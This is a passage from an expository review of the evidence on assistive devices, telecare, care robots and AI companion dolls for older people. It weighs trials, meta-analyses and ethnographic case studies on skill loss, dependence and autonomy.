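2. From their positions, the software estimates which of five steps the person has reached: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. It also estimates how responsive the person is. Because it can't be certain of either, it works with probabilities.
3. If the person seems to be managing, the system does nothing.
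4. If the person seems stuck, it plays a short spoken prompt with their name, such as "Can you turn the water on?"
5. If more help seems necessary, it plays a more specific prompt ("try turning the silver knobs"), or adds a video of someone doing the step.
6. If this doesn't work either, it calls a carer.

If a person rarely responds to simple prompts, the software can skip them and give a fuller one. Unless the software calls the carer, the person does the physical work, and if prompts come only when necessary, the person also gets a chance to remember each step alone. Graded prompting might therefore preserve a skill that constant instruction would replace.

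Mihailidis and colleagues tested COACH in a non-randomised study of six residents of a care facility in Toronto. Each resident washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks, alternating between ten sessions without COACH and ten with it. The table shows the average number of the five handwashing steps that residents completed without a human carer's help.

| Resident | Without COACH | With COACH | Without again | With again |
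|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 92 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Woman, 88, severe dementia | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The third block shows how people did without the device after two weeks of using it, which makes this study unusually relevant to skill loss. The five residents with moderate dementia averaged 4.3 steps in the first block, 4.8 with COACH and 4.5 in the third block. There was therefore no sign that using COACH had made them worse without it. Their average did fall once COACH was removed, and Mihailidis and colleagues conclude that the device was supporting people rather than teaching them. But two weeks is a short time to lose a habit, and the study had no control group.

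At least some of the gain with COACH must have come from something other than its prompts. If each of the five residents had the planned 20 sessions with the device, they completed about 48 more steps in those sessions than in the 20 without it, but only about 25 of the steps they completed were in response to a prompt. The most obvious explanation is the carer's behaviour. In the sessions without COACH, she stood by and prompted whenever she thought it necessary, and a step she had helped with didn't count as independent. In the sessions with COACH, she waited in the corridor. Some residents may have done more because nobody stepped in first, as Baltes's work in nursing homes would suggest.

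The 89-year-old woman's perfect five out of five is also puzzling, because she regularly skipped the soap, ignored the device's prompts to use it, and used it only when a person told her to.

The system often misjudged what people were doing. When a resident was doing a step correctly, it still gave a prompt 26% of the time, most often to use soap they had already used. These false alarms confused and annoyed people, and one woman told the device to shut up. Confused residents were less likely to finish the task. Giving the least help that works requires knowing when someone needs help, and a system that misjudges this can disrupt a person who was managing well.

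The study also doesn't show that grading the prompts made a difference, because it didn't compare them with a version of COACH that always gave the fullest prompt.

### Equipment and changes to the home

The best-known trial of ordinary equipment is much older. In *Effectiveness of assistive technology and environmental interventions in maintaining independence* (1999), William Mann and colleagues assigned 104 frail people living at home in western New York to two groups of 52. They assessed everyone's abilities and homes, then gave one group the devices and home alterations its members seemed to need. The other group had usual services, which could include nursing, meals, and help with shopping and personal care.

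Baker (1999), in *Low-Tech Devices, Home Adaptations Preserve Independence, Reduce Health-Care Costs*, reports that the equipment group got about 14 devices each, mostly simple ones such as bath benches, canes, walkers and kitchen aids. The group also got 69 home alterations in total, such as handrails and lower shelves, and most of these alterations cost less than $500. The control group got about two devices each and eight alterations in total.

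Both groups lost ability over 18 months, but the control group lost significantly more. The researchers measured ability with the Functional Independence Measure, which rates on a seven-point scale how much help someone needs with each activity. The control group's average for walking fell from 5.43 to 4.77 and for dressing from 5.29 to 4.09, while the equipment group showed no significant decline in either. A fall from 5 to 4 means that a person who needed only supervision now needs some physical help.

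These scores measure performance with aids. Someone who crosses the room alone with a walker scores nearly as high as someone who needs no walker, so the equipment group could have kept their scores while their unaided walking got worse. The trial shows that they depended less on other people, which was presumably what mattered to many of them, but not that they kept more of their own strength or balance.

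However, the comparison is partly between help from devices and help from people. A woman who washes herself using a bath bench gets more practice at washing than she would if an assistant bathed her. So people may lose less skill through disuse with a device than with the help it replaces, even if they would keep more by managing without help.

The equipment group's health care also cost much less, $14,173 per person compared with $31,610, mainly because the control group spent more on care in institutions. In groups of 52, a few long hospital or nursing-home stays can account for much of such a gap, so a larger trial might find a smaller saving.

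Unlike Mann's trial, *The impact of assistive technology and environmental interventions on function* (2002) rated people both with and without their devices. It followed 109 people with developmental disabilities, aged 35 and over, who were trying to move out of institutions. The ratings covered 32 activities and were made at the start and about three years later. However, the researchers did not assign the equipment at random. If Mann and colleagues had rated their two groups with and without devices, they could have calculated the skill-loss effect directly.

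### Walking with the robot off

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exercise with a wearable hip-assist robot improved physical function and walking efficiency*, report a trial that allows this calculation. They randomly assigned 60 older South Koreans (average age about 76) to exercise with or without EX1, a 2.1-kilogram robot that straps around the waist and thighs and helps swing the legs. Both groups did 18 one-hour sessions with a physiotherapist over six weeks, climbing stairs, stepping around obstacles and walking on different surfaces.

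A physiotherapist who didn't know which people had trained with the robot took all the measurements while it was off. The table shows people's comfortable walking speed in metres per second.

| | Before | After 6 weeks | 1 month later | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise with the robot | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Exercise without it | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

Three months after the last session, unaided walking speed had risen by 0.14 metres per second in the robot group and 0.05 in the control group. The skill-loss effect is the difference, +0.09 metres per second, which is a gain from using the device. The robot group also used 23% less energy to walk than before the trial, compared with 6% less in the control group. Neither result fits the idea that mechanical help necessarily weakens the person who gets it.

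The trial was small, and participants knew which group they were in, so those in the treatment group may have walked faster for the tester. The researchers didn't track how active people were outside the sessions. Samsung developed the robot, and some of the researchers worked for Samsung or another robot company. None of the participants had conditions that affect walking, so the results may not apply to the people most likely to need the help.

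How people used the robot matters even more. Lee and colleagues kept the exercise at a level that participants rated as somewhat hard to hard, partly by adjusting how much the robot helped. Both groups therefore worked about equally hard, and people using the robot could probably do more for the same effort. A good physiotherapist uses a supporting arm in much the same way. Some robots can also deliberately make walking harder. In *Feasibility and Effects of a Gait Assistance and Gait Resistance Training Program*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied training that combined assistance with resistance, but they had no control group.

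Someone who buys a hip robot to make the walk to the shops less tiring will probably want as much help as it can give. Their muscles may then do less work on each trip, but the robot may also get them out on days when they would have stayed in. Eighteen hours of supervised exercise can't show what the net effect would be after a year of daily use.

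## Long-term studies of device users and care homes

Losing a skill through disuse may take years, so even the 18-month reminder trial was probably too short to detect it. Observational studies can follow people for a decade or more, or survey thousands at once. But nobody assigns their participants a device at random, so it is hard to tell whether using a device changed people's abilities or their abilities determined who used one.

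### Digital dementia and technological reserve

In an abstract for the 14th Panhellenic Conference on Alzheimer's Disease (2025), Anna Dimotaki credits the German neuroscientist Manfred Spitzer with the term "digital dementia", meaning lasting problems with memory, attention and thinking supposedly caused by excessive or improper use of technology. If the hypothesis is right, a lifetime of using digital devices should worsen older people's cognition.

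*The Living Lab Concept* (2026) describes the rival hypothesis, "technological reserve", as the idea that using digital technology leads to better cognition than a person's age, brain injury or stage of disease would predict. In a policy brief, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), Jared Benge and Michael Scullin, who also led the trial of reminder and voice recorder apps, suggest three ways this could happen. Technology may engage people in complex mental activity, connect them with family and friends, and help them remember things through calendars, reminders and notes.

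The third way differs from the other two because a calendar can help someone cope without improving their memory. Doctors diagnose dementia partly by how well a person manages daily life, so someone who uses a calendar well might get a diagnosis later, even if their unaided memory was declining as fast as anyone else's. That would be a support effect, in the terms used for skill loss.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

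*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) pooled 57 observational studies of 411,430 adults over 50, whose average age was about 69 at the start. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment than people who didn't (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that measured decline over time, users' rate of decline was about 26% lower (hazard ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.84).

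A reduction in odds differs slightly from a reduction in risk. If 20% of non-users were impaired, their odds of impairment would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives users odds of 0.105, meaning about 9.5% of them would be impaired. Their risk would be about half that of non-users, which would still be a very large effect if technology had caused it.

The supplement to *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* shows that 42 of the 54 odds ratios came from cognitive tests and 12 from diagnoses. Because tests of memory or attention mostly measure what people can do unaided, they provide better evidence on lasting ability than most device trials do. But, like the test in the 18-month reminder trial, these tests measure general ability and could miss the loss of a particular skill that a device replaces.

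None of the studies found that technology users had a higher risk of impairment. In a report by the television station KVIA, Scullin calls this consistency "really quite rare". It is good evidence that ordinary computer use does not do severe harm, because severe harm would probably have appeared in at least one of them. It is weaker evidence of a benefit, because most of the studies share possible biases that could push their results in the same direction.

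### People who stop using computers

One such bias is reverse causation. A woman in the early stages of dementia may find her email confusing and give it up, years before a diagnosis. A survey would then count her as a non-user with cognitive impairment, although her impairment caused the non-use. Of the 54 odds ratios, 37 came from studies that measured technology use and cognition at the same time, so those ratios don't show which came first.

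Two studies link poorer cognition to less use of technology. The supplement summarises one by Kaye and colleagues (2014), which used software to track how much older people used their computers. People with and without mild cognitive impairment used their computers about equally at first, but over time those with impairment used them less. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that people with lower cognitive ability were less likely to start using the internet.

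Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that computer use in late life was associated with about half the risk of developing cognitive impairment (hazard ratio 0.47), but computer use in midlife was not associated with lower risk (1.02). If using computers built up cognitive reserve, midlife use should have helped too, whereas reverse causation would produce this pattern. However, few people of that generation can have used computers much in midlife, so the comparison may be unreliable.

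Adjusting for people's cognitive scores at the start is a partial remedy, because someone who has declined from a high level can still score as normal on a single test. The supplement lists adjustments for earlier cognition for only four of the 54 odds ratios, and for three of the seven studies with hazard ratios.

Several teams have analysed the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and reached different results. Takeuchi and colleagues (2022) found 28% to 37% less dementia among computer users over five years, after adjusting for many factors, including one memory test. Yang and colleagues (2023) found 15% less over more than 12 years. Reverse causation would produce a smaller difference over a longer period, because early dementia affects computer use mainly in the last few years before diagnosis, but the two analyses also differed in other ways.

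Xu and colleagues (2024) found no association between computer use and dementia after adjusting for fluid intelligence and prospective memory. This may mean that sharper people are more likely to use computers and less likely to develop dementia. But if computer use protects against dementia by keeping people sharp, adjusting for sharpness would remove a real benefit. An observational study with one cognitive assessment can't show which explanation is right.

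Studies that measure both internet use and cognition repeatedly provide better evidence. Kamin and colleagues (2021) found that internet use predicted later cognition more consistently than cognition predicted later internet use, while Yu and Fiebig (2020) found associations in both directions. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025), an American cohort study, looked at people who started or stopped particular activities. Those who started shopping, banking or ordering medicines online had a slower decline in orientation (awareness of things like the date). Those who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in memory, though this result was barely statistically significant. Here too, people might stop because they have begun to lose track of their orders.

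Randomised trials avoid the problem, and two small ones in the supplement found no benefit. In a trial of 191 older people, Slegers and colleagues (2009) found that getting them to use computers made no difference to their cognition. In the PRISM trial, 150 people with a computer did no better after 12 months than 150 controls. Neither trial found evidence of harm, but a year is probably too short to detect either a reserve or a slow loss.

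### Education, wealth and health

Older people who started using computers early were often richer, healthier and better educated than those who didn't, and all three are associated with better cognition in old age. Benge and Scullin report that their results remained significant after they accounted for such factors. According to their brief, 22 of the 54 studies adjusted for health, 15 for socioeconomic status, 12 for social support and 30 for cognitive reserve, which includes factors such as mentally demanding work and lifelong learning.

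Of the 54 odds ratios, 24 were not adjusted for anything, even age. To address this, Benge and Scullin tested whether studies that adjusted for a factor gave different results from studies that didn't. This check is useful, but it can't remove the influence of wealth from a study that never measured wealth. The studies being compared also covered different populations and devices, which could hide a real difference due to adjustment.

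The hazard ratios are more reliable in this respect, because all seven studies adjusted for at least age, education and, except in one study of men only, sex. Most also adjusted for health. This may be one reason the hazard ratio of 0.74 is much closer to no effect than the odds ratio of 0.42, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Adjusting for more factors tends to shrink the association further. Almeida-Meza and colleagues (2021) followed an English cohort for 15 years and found that internet users had a hazard ratio for dementia of 0.74 with basic adjustments. The ratio rose to 0.82 and was no longer statistically significant after they also adjusted for wealth, illness, exercise and other factors. The ratio for mobile phone users (0.80) remained significant after full adjustment. A modest benefit from some kinds of technology is therefore still plausible, but the 58%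 figure almost certainly exaggerates it.

### Why computer use may not predict the effects of AI

Even if using computers did protect people's minds, handing tasks to an AI assistant might not. Someone booking a train ticket online in 2005 had to find the right website, compare times and prices, type in their card details and work out what to do if the page failed to load. If an AI agent books the ticket, they may only have to say where they are going and approve the result.

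Older device users could be benefiting from the mental effort of adapting to new technology. The psychologist Walter Boot, quoted in a news feature republished by POZ, found Benge and Scullin's conclusions plausible because the adults in the studies had spent decades "having to adapt to a rapidly changing technological environment". An assistant that understands ordinary speech removes much of that effort.

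Computers also often gave people new things to do. Emailing a grandson abroad seldom replaced anything more demanding, and it gave people a reason to write. An AI that drafts the email takes over a task the person was already doing, so their writing skills are more likely to go unused. Someone who argues with the AI about a crossword clue might get more mental exercise than before, so the effect probably depends on what the person uses the AI for.

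The studies in the meta-analysis can't show whether people who leave tasks to an AI become less able to do them unaided. The studies, published between 2010 and 2024, measured the use of computers, phones, the internet or social media, usually without recording how much of a task the device did. Most of the participants had little or no experience of handing decisions to software. In a useful cohort study, researchers would ask people which tasks they now leave to an AI and test them on those tasks unaided every few years.

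AI could also help people with failing memories keep using the internet for longer, by explaining a confusing bank page or finding a lost message. If contact with other people is what protects cognition, this benefit might outweigh the loss of practice.

### Equipment and hours of help

Older surveys of canes, bath seats and similar equipment raise the same problem of cause and effect in a simpler form. If a man gets a walker, his wife may no longer need to help him across the room. But he may also get the walker because he is becoming frailer, and so need more of her help with everything else.

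Users look more disabled than non-users because disability is usually the reason for getting a device. These invented figures show how this can hide a real saving in help:

| | Without equipment | With equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disability | 80 people, 4 hours of help a week each | 20 people, 2 hours each |
| Severe disability | 20 people, 20 hours each | 80 people, 16 hours each |
| Average for all | 7.2 hours | 13.2 hours |

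At each level of disability, people with equipment get less help than people without it. But on average, people with equipment get six hours more help, because most of them are severely disabled. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that equipment makes people dependent.

*Does assistive technology substitute for personal assistance among the disabled elderly?* (Hoenig, Taylor and Sloan, 2003) analysed a 1994 survey of 2,368 Americans over 65 who had trouble with at least one basic daily activity. After adjustment for disability, health, cognitive impairment, income and other factors, people who used equipment received 3.8 fewer hours of help a week than those who did not (confidence interval 1.1 to 6.5).

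*Reconsidering Substitution in Long-Term Care*, by Agree, Freedman and colleagues, used another American survey from the mid-1990s and separated unpaid help from paid care. People who used equipment received fewer hours of help from family and friends, especially if they were unmarried, had more education or had better cognition. For these same groups, however, equipment seemed to add to paid care rather than replace it. People with cognitive impairment were less likely to substitute equipment for either kind of help, possibly because they need someone to remind them how to use it.

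The raw figures from that survey seem to show the same bias as the invented example. In *The impact of assistive devices on community-dwelling older adults*, Marasinghe, Chaurasia and colleagues (2022) calculated a standardised difference of 0.22 in hours of unpaid help between users and non-users, with users apparently getting more. They interpret this as no difference, although the confidence interval (0.15 to 0.28) excludes zero. They also rate the overall evidence on equipment and unpaid help as low-quality, because it comes from only these two surveys, each of which questioned people once.

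Adjusting for disability can't remove every difference. A widow may buy a bath seat because she has no one nearby to help her, so a lack of help could lead to equipment use rather than result from it. Meng, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *The Use of Mobility Devices and Personal Assistance*, tried to deal with this by modelling who uses a mobility device and who gets help together, which allows for unmeasured factors that affect both. Among 3,211 older Americans with mobility difficulties, using a device halved the odds of getting help (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.29 to 0.86). The method relies on assumptions that can't be fully checked with the survey data, but the result agrees with Hoenig's.

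National trends are less clear. The US Department of Health and Human Services found that help with bathing and toileting had declined since the mid-1990s, but the decline coincided with a rise in equipment use only for bathing.

Less help probably means more independence for many of these people. It may also mean less company, as it did for the nursing home residents whose helpers talked to them while dressing them. Hours of help don't measure skill loss, because they reflect how well people manage with their devices.

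### Robots and restraint in Japanese nursing homes

Some nursing homes tie residents to beds or chairs to prevent falls and wandering, leaving them almost no control over where they go. A bed sensor that tells staff when someone gets up might make restraint less necessary. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that Japanese nursing homes with more robots used physical restraint less and had fewer pressure ulcers.

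They defined robots broadly, including monitoring devices such as bed sensors, machines that help staff lift residents, and devices that help residents move about. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that monitoring robots were most closely linked to the reductions in restraint use and pressure ulcers. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated with Productivity* (2024) gives reductions of 26% for pressure ulcers and 7% for residents' falls at night, but no figure for restraint use.

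The data came from surveys in 2020 and 2022, and 265 homes answered both, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*. Surveying the same homes twice lets researchers compare changes within each home, so a home that has always been well run doesn't distort the result. But it doesn't account for other changes in the same period. For example, a new manager might buy bed sensors and forbid restraint in the same year, and the pandemic disrupted staffing and routines throughout.

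Robots may have improved care by helping homes keep staff. Homes with more robots had more care workers and lost fewer of them. But *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, a study of over 1,000 Japanese homes surveyed in 2020, 2022 and 2024, found that homes with more staff per resident had fewer pressure ulcers, though they did not clearly use less restraint. If robots reduce restraint, they may do so more directly, by alerting staff when a resident needs help.

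Eggleston, Iizuka, Lee and a fourth researcher, Ellie Xi, used a stronger method in a separate study of about 860 homes in 2017, which Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center describes in *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* (2026). They used the fact that some prefectures subsidised robots more generously than others. The reasoning goes like this:

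1. A subsidy leads some homes to buy robots that they wouldn't otherwise have bought.
2. A home doesn't choose its prefecture's subsidy, so the subsidy shouldn't depend on how good its manager is.
3. If generous and less generous prefectures are otherwise similar, any difference in staffing between their homes should come from the extra robots.
4. Dividing the difference in staffing by the difference in robot adoption gives the effect of adopting robots.

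Suppose subsidies raised the share of homes with robots by 20 percentage points and average staffing by 5%. The extra robots would have to account for the whole 5%, so the homes that bought them because of the subsidies would have about 25% more staff (5 ÷ 0.20).

The researchers estimated that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. All of the growth was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time, so residents may not have received more hours of care. The estimates would also be wrong if prefectures with generous robot subsidies helped homes to hire staff in other ways. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots showed only about 4% more care workers. The researchers think this figure is lower because homes with staff shortages are more likely to buy robots, which would hide much of the benefit.

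This study did not measure restraint, so the evidence on restraint is still a correlation. The subsidy method would test it better if enough homes recorded how often and for how long they restrained people. Researchers would also need to know what carers do after an alert. If a resident gets up at night and a carer walks with her to the window, the sensor has given her more freedom. If the carer puts her straight back to bed, she is no longer tied down but has little more say in where she goes.

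The three researchers note in their brief that devices that help residents move about were associated with more falls. They suggest that frail people have problems when they use new technology to become more mobile. Without a record of how far residents walked, it is impossible to tell whether the devices made each walk more dangerous or whether residents fell more often because they walked more.

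## Observation of devices in daily use

Ethnographers study eldercare devices by spending long periods with people, watching what they do and asking them about it. An ethnographer in a nursing home at night can see what a carer does when a bed sensor goes off, which a survey counting the home's sensors would not show. These studies involve few people and don't test what anyone can do unaided, but they record events that trials seldom count.

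Observation can also reveal effects that an average hides. Suppose ten people with location trackers each go out two more times a week because their families worry less, and ten others go out two fewer times because their families keep calling them home. A trial would find no average effect on outings, even though the trackers changed how often all twenty people went out.

### Three households in the ATTILA trial

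In *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia*, Lariviere, Poland and colleagues (2021) followed ten people with dementia and their ten carers, from nine households in the group that received ATTILA's full telecare package. The package did not clearly delay moves into care homes. Matthew Lariviere visited each household about once a month, up to six times, for one to five hours at a time. He made 60 visits, totalling 208 hours.

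The visiting researcher looked for households that differed in the severity of the dementia, the equipment, and the carer's relationship to the person with dementia. During visits he asked questions such as "What are you doing?" as things happened, so that people with poor memories didn't have to describe a typical week. The research team gave everyone a pseudonym and grouped his observations into three patterns.

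In the first pattern, people fitted a device into the care they already had. Sam Brown, who had mild cognitive impairment, shared a house with his wife, and their daughter and son-in-law lived in the converted garage. Whenever anyone walked past, a box by the front door played a recording of his daughter reminding him to lock the door. Sam found this useful, but it annoyed the others, who heard it every time they went to put on their shoes. Sam turned the recording off and left the box where it was. He said that seeing it was now enough to remind him, and Lariviere confirmed this on several visits.

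The box was still helping Sam, though an equipment check would probably have listed it as out of use, and he had decided for himself how much help he wanted. He had also unintentionally tested what happens when a prompt becomes weaker, and he kept the habit. But nobody took the box away, so it isn't clear whether he would have remembered without it. He may also have been more careful with a researcher watching.

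The second pattern was replacing care with technology. Arthur Clyde had moderate dementia and lived alone. On weekdays his son Mark and daughter-in-law Cathy worked in his front room, which they had turned into an office. Mark also used to visit at least one day each weekend to check whether Arthur had heated and eaten his meals. Then the local authority gave Arthur a wrist-worn falls detector. Mark felt reassured that the call centre would tell him about a fall, and he began to phone at weekends instead of visiting.

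The falls detector couldn't show whether Arthur had eaten, so Mark now had to rely on his father's memory. Arthur also lost some of his son's company, though the loss was fairly small because he still saw Mark and Cathy on weekdays. Mark gained some free time, which might help him go on caring for longer. But Mark made the decision. Arthur could presumably take off the wristband if he disliked it, but that wouldn't necessarily have brought Mark back on Saturdays.

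In the third pattern, technology disrupted daily life. William Anansi, who also had moderate dementia, lived alone across the city from his daughter Claire. She hoped that a location tracker supplied by his council would let him leave the house when he wished and let her find him if he got lost. During one of Lariviere's visits, William went out without telling her. The call centre traced him to a nearby market where he often went for Caribbean food. Claire phoned him and asked the operator to call him through the tracker's speaker as well. He ignored the calls for ten minutes, then answered and told her he had eaten lunch. She told him to come home, and the operator soon reported that he seemed to be on a bus back.

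Lariviere and colleagues treat this as a case of technology constraining someone, which seems fair, since William was somewhere he knew and had shown no sign of being lost. However, he did get to the market and eat his lunch, and without the tracker Claire might have tried harder to stop him going out alone. The tracker may therefore have allowed him more outings but less freedom on each. He could refuse to answer, but he couldn't stop the call centre from finding him as long as he carried it.

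### Refusing, adapting and being overruled

People in other households resisted their devices more openly, though this didn't always get them what they wanted. Lillian Campbell, who had severe dementia, tore out the cable of the bed sensor under her mattress. Her son Kenneth bought a CCTV system and watched the downstairs rooms, where she lived, on monitors in his living room upstairs. She ended up more closely watched than before, since a bed sensor detects little more than whether someone is in bed.

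Violet Draper, who had mild dementia, was reluctant to use her pendant alarm. When she fell and the pendant failed to detect it, she chose not to press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Her son Thomas asked the service for a wrist-worn detector and reminded her every day to press the button if she fell. She grumbled but nodded. Some weeks later she fell and broke her leg. The new detector missed that fall too, but she remembered to press the button. In a trial, this would count as the device getting help to her, although it only worked because her son had reminded her every day for weeks.

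Mary and Michael Stewart, who both had dementia, ignored their electronic calendar-clock. When their daughter asked them the date, Michael read it off a set of wooden calendar blocks across the room. Somebody had to turn the blocks every day, but both had known that kind of calendar for much longer.

Mrs Archer, who had severe dementia, lost far more control than William or Lillian did. Her cooker had a device that switched it off automatically to prevent fires. One night a granddaughter who was staying with her fell asleep while frying chicken. She woke to the smell of burning and put the hot pan on the worktop, where it started a fire. The device couldn't prevent a fire once the pan was off the cooker. The housing manager decided to remove the cooker, with the agreement of Mrs Archer's carer, a family friend called Anthony. Care workers would provide her meals. Mrs Archer hadn't caused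 the fire, and she said she wanted to keep cooking her own Caribbean food.

The decision to take away her cooker did the harm, although Lariviere and colleagues list this as another disruption by technology. If anything, the cut-off device may have allowed her to keep cooking until then. The case does show how people can lose a skill for reasons other than relying on a machine. Others judge a task too dangerous and remove the means of doing it, so the person gets no more practice.

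### Care or coercion

A European research project called EFORTT studied control over telecare on a larger scale. *Ethical implications of home telecare for older people* (Mort, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) describes its fieldwork in England, Spain, the Netherlands and Norway between 2008 and 2011. The researchers watched people use telecare, shadowed staff at work, and held panels at which older citizens discussed the technology. Older people worried that services would use it to replace hands-on care and cut costs. Roughly the same thing happened in Arthur Clyde's family, on a small scale and without any official deciding it.

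The project's researchers asked whether home monitoring was care or coercion. They argued that it can coerce older people unless services respect the different ways people respond to it, including not using a device or using it in ways its designers would call misuse. On this view, Sam Brown's silent box is a success, and Lillian Campbell's son and the service should have taken her torn cable seriously as a response to the monitoring.

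Celia Roberts, one of the researchers, gives a bleaker example in an account published by Lancaster University. She went with a social worker to review the telecare of an older woman in a tiny bungalow. The woman had carers every day, but she had not left the house for twelve months and seemed to have no prospect of getting to the hairdresser or the shops. Roberts concluded that telecare can turn a home into "a kind of trap".

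One visit can't show that telecare kept the woman indoors, because she may already have been too frail to go out when she got it. But a trial that counted moves into care homes would record her year indoors as a good outcome.

Monitoring might also change what people do without anyone telling them to. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, an analysis of American policy, cites a warning that people may "normalize" their behaviour when sensors track their routines. A woman who likes to stay in bed until eleven might start getting up at eight because a late morning brings a worried phone call. The analysis also cites gerontologists who compare monitoring to living in an institution, since any departure from routine brings in a carer.

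Some evidence suggests that sensors change behaviour, though not always for the worse. In the interviews for *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, some older people said that knowing about an activity sensor had motivated them to move more. Others found the sensors intrusive because they gave off light at night. Moving more is probably good for them, but the same pressure of being measured could push someone towards a routine they don't want.

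Other people like being monitored. In a Singapore study, *Early Detection of Mild Cognitive Impairment With In-Home Sensors*, 41 of 49 participants gave positive feedback at the end of the study. One person who lived alone wrote that they felt very safe going out because someone was monitoring their movements. Claire hoped her father's tracker would do the same for him. Participants may have been polite to the researchers, but the comment is a reason not to assume that monitoring always feels like control.

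The EFORTT researchers turned their findings into questions for services to ask before installing anything. As summarised in *What is quality in assisted living technology?*, the questions include who is connected to the system, how the device might change the home, and who will actively use it. The last question would have been useful in William's case, because Claire and the call centre used the tracker he carried.

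### Robots that needed looking after

Much of the work that keeps telecare going is easy to overlook. Roberts and her colleague Maggie Mort found that monitoring-centre staff had to assess complicated situations and sometimes stayed on the line with a person in crisis until the ambulance came, although others saw the staff as technicians who answered calls.

The anthropologist James Wright found a different kind of hidden work in a Japanese care home. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, he says he spent seven months there observing how staff provided care before any robots arrived, how they used three robots, and what happened after the robots left. They were Hug, a machine for lifting people; PARO, the robot seal; and Pepper, the talking humanoid. Wright describes the home's attempts to adopt them as failures.

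One reason was that "the care robots themselves required care", as Wright says in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. Staff had to move, clean, start and operate the robots, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them throughout their use, and put them away afterwards. The home's director eventually decided that none of the three robots had saved his staff enough time.

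This helps explain why trials have found so little evidence that robots free up staff. A researcher doesn't see most of this work when recording how a resident behaves during a 15-minute session with a robot seal that a research assistant brings and takes away. In an ordinary care home, a care worker does it, often in time she could have spent with residents.

Wright studied one home, and new equipment usually takes the most effort in the first months. The staff also had reason to judge the robots by how much work they saved, while a resident who enjoyed the seal might have judged them differently. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021), like the surveys of Japanese homes, links robots to lower turnover among care workers. Both this link and Wright's account could be true, because those surveys counted bed sensors as robots,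 and a sensor under a mattress needs much less attention than Pepper.

Care workers in the Guro district of Seoul also found that robots made work for them, but they thought it worthwhile. Their clients are older people who live alone with talking dolls. Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol* quotes an extract from the news site Rest of World in which about six workers said that maintaining the dolls had increased their workload, but that the dolls comforted people and served as the workers' eyes and ears. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) reports that the dolls also alert relatives when their sensors detect an emergency. The difference may be due to the setting, since staff in Wright's care home were already there to see how residents were, whereas the Seoul workers can't be with every client all day.

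### A woman who prefers her doll to people

The Seoul dolls are called Hyodol, and their maker says about 14,500 are in use in South Korea. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone in Yongin, south of Seoul, told the news agency AFP that she prefers her doll to people (*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, Geo News, 2026). This is one case reported by journalists, and it doesn't show how other users feel.

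An older South Korean woman received a Hyodol doll from her local authority. It greets her when she comes home, sings to her, reminds her about meals and medicines, and tells her it loves her. Before she got it, she was severely depressed after back surgery and spent hours alone in pain, staring at the ceiling. She told AFP that nothing is harder at her age than being hurt by people, and that she never gets hurt with Hyodol. The television report *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* (Ma and Van Trieste) shows her calling the doll better than her daughter, because it is right beside her and her daughter lives far away.

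This sounds like emotional dependence, but her preference isn't enough to show it, because she had little contact with her daughter anyway. The doll may have given her company she lacked, or it may have made her less inclined to look for company. To find out, we would need to know how often she saw people before and after it arrived, and how she copes when it is away for repair.

The company designed the doll to seem dependent on its user. Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company, told AFP that many older Koreans have spent their lives working to provide for their families and feel empty when nobody needs them any more. In one of the first scripts she wrote, the doll asks a returning user where they have been, then says it waited all day and would like to come along next time. This greeting could make users feel guilty about going out, or it could make coming home to an empty flat easier, so that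 they go out more. The doll also asks people to hold its hand or pat its head. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, report that many users treat it as a grandchild, make clothes for it and tuck it in.

Several parties share control over the doll. The company writes the scripts, and local authorities often choose who gets one. Users must agree before the company shares recordings about their sleep, mood, meals or pain with their welfare workers. This gives users some control, but someone who loves the doll and got it free from the local authority may find it hard to refuse.

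Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who lives alone in Seoul, became more active after getting the same doll. In a Korea Herald story carried by Dawn, he says a welfare centre gave him a Hyodol two years earlier, when he rarely saw friends and ate at irregular hours. Its constant reminders to drink water, take his medicine and go outside annoyed him at first, but he began to get up earlier and go for walks. His case and Bang's are only two individual examples, but they suggest that the same product can play very different roles in people's lives.

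### A robot in an ailing couple's home

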